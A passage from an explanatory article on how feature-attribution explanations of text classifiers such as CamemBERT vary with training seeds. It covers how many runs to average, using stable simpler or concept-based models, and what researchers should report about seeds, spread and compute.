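Psychologists know this as the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to calculate how long a test must be to give reliable scores. Solving it for m gives the number of runs needed to reach a target correlation ρ:

m = ρ(1 − r) / ( r(1 − ρ) )

| Correlation between two runs | Runs for 0.80 | Runs for 0.90 | Runs for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 23 | 51 | 108 |
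| 0.25 | 12 | 27 | 57 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 14 | 29 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

For the two short news texts that Bogaert and colleagues studied, explanations from different runs had correlations of about 0.15 and 0.4. If another team trained its own runs and wanted its mean explanation to correlate with theirs at 0.9, both teams would need about 51 runs for the first text and 14 for the second. Training 51 runs at eight minutes each takes almost seven hours. Explaining 1,000 articles takes another four minutes per run, or 3.4 hours in total.

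Because r varies from text to text and isn't known in advance, a developer can train about ten runs, estimate r for a sample of texts, and use the formula to decide how many more to add. The formula describes the explanation as a whole. If one word's score varies unusually widely, estimating its average takes more runs.

A stable mean can still describe the deployed model poorly. At r = 0.15, the mean of 51 runs is reproducible, but another single run correlates with it at only about 0.37. In the two-word example, run A gives "warm" and "funny" weights of 1.4 and 0.6, and run B gives them 0.4 and 1.6. The mean weights are 0.9 and 1.1, so the two words appear to matter about equally, although they do not in either run. If the developer deploys run A, deleting "warm" lowers the score by 1.4, not the mean of 0.9.

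The mean weights do describe a model that averages the outputs of both runs. More generally, the mean explanation for any set of models is the explanation for an ensemble that averages their outputs, if the explanations are signed gradients, Integrated Gradients with a shared baseline, or exact SHAP scores. A developer who wants to show people the mean explanation should therefore use the ensemble to make the predictions, which multiplies the computation for each prediction by the number of runs.

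### Models with less room to vary

Freezing the pretrained part of CamemBERT made its explanations more stable, but a much simpler model can remove the dependence on the seed altogether. Bogaert and colleagues, for example, enriched a logistic regression model with patterns from CamemBERT. The model's original 19 features include the shares of adjectives, first-person pronouns, numbers, quotation marks, negations and long words. Training always ends at the same solution, so each text has one fixed explanation.

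To show this explanation as highlighted words, the team divides each feature's coefficient among the words that contribute to it. For example, if expressive punctuation has a coefficient of 0.6 in favor of opinion, and an article labeled opinion contains three such marks, each mark gets 0.2. A word that contributes to several features gets the sum of its shares. Features that favor the other label count as zero, so the highlights show only the evidence for the decision.

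Even this explanation is incomplete. Two of the features, vocabulary variety and average word length, describe the text as a whole, so highlighted words can't show them. The explanation is also stable only if the dataset and features stay the same.

The simple model is less accurate than CamemBERT. It makes 111 errors per 1,000 test articles, while the 100 CamemBERT runs closest to one another make 43 to 50. The enriched version adds nine features, which cover time expressions, verbs of thinking and quoting, discourse markers such as "in short", and how concrete the words are, but they narrow the gap by less than a point on the same test. On articles from *Le Soir*, the enriched version is still about ten points below the best CamemBERT run.

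This combination is still attractive because the unstable models help identify what to look for, while a stable model makes the decisions. Fitting the original logistic regression takes only half a second, and explaining 1,000 articles takes four seconds. Whether more than twice as many errors is acceptable depends on what the decisions are for.

Madsen and colleagues want to constrain large models during training instead of replacing them. Their Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has an extra layer that divides each output score into contributions from a fixed library of concepts:

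output score = sum of the concept contributions + remainder

The division is exact because the model computes its output this way. The model also trains on texts with masked words, so removing a word to measure its effect doesn't give it an unfamiliar kind of input. According to Madsen and colleagues, the model comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

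Without a shared library, even the units of an explanation can depend on the seed. The paper cites evidence that sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding interpretable features inside a trained model, find different features when trained with different seeds.

Even with a shared library, two runs can give the same concept different weights. If both give a word an output score of 4, one could get 3 from the concept "praise" and 1 from "humor", while the other gets 1 and 3, and both divisions would be exact. To find out whether the method reduces such differences, researchers would have to train the same design with several seeds and compare the contributions. This would be very expensive at 8 billion parameters, so it makes sense to start with smaller versions.

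### What to report

Readers can't tell what varied between runs from a seed number alone. Apicella and colleagues recommend recording the random states for the initial weights, the data order and the dropout separately, along with the software, the hardware and any settings that make calculations deterministic. For a fine-tuned model, developers should also report which layers they trained and whether all the runs started from the same pretrained model.

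A paper should report the number of runs trained, the number kept, and the rule for choosing between them, because trying many seeds and keeping the best can make a result look better than it is. Dodge and colleagues substantially improved on earlier published validation results for BERT by changing only the seeds. The paper should also report how many texts were left out because the runs disagreed on the label. Apicella and colleagues advise treating such cases as uncertain, instead of giving each a single prediction and explanation without comment.

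No fixed number of runs is always enough, and the ALBERT study shows that four can be misleading. Apicella and colleagues used different numbers of networks to estimate the share that comes close to the best accuracy. The typical standard deviation of the estimate was 9.7 percentage points with 10 networks and 3.2 points with 100. They warn that 100 may be too few for other tasks or measures.

For a single text, readers need the spread of each word's score as well as its average. In the two-word example, "funny" has the higher average, but the ranges of 0.4 to 1.4 for "warm" and 0.6 to 1.6 for "funny" overlap so much that the ranking means little. The box plots of Bogaert and colleagues show this spread. Apicella and colleagues suggest reporting either the standard deviation or how often a feature is among the top k. The frequency is easy to understand but needs enough runs. Its standard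 error is 4 percentage points if a word is in the top five in 80 of 100 runs, but about 13 if it is there in 8 of 10.

If the attribution method samples at random, the report should include the control described earlier, which repeats the explanation for the same run. For a deterministic method such as LRP, naming the method and its settings is enough.

Reporting the compute used helps others decide whether they can repeat the analysis. The report should list the time to train a run separately from the time to explain its decisions, because the ratio varies. With CamemBERT and LRP, training a run takes longer than explaining its decisions on 1,000 articles, but explanation could easily take longer than training with a sampling method that needs thousands of altered versions of each text.

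When a single run makes the decisions, its explanation should come first, followed by how common that explanation is among equally accurate runs. For example, an applicant whose cover letter was rejected might be told, "The model relied most on the word 'assisted'. So did 31 of 100 equally accurate models."
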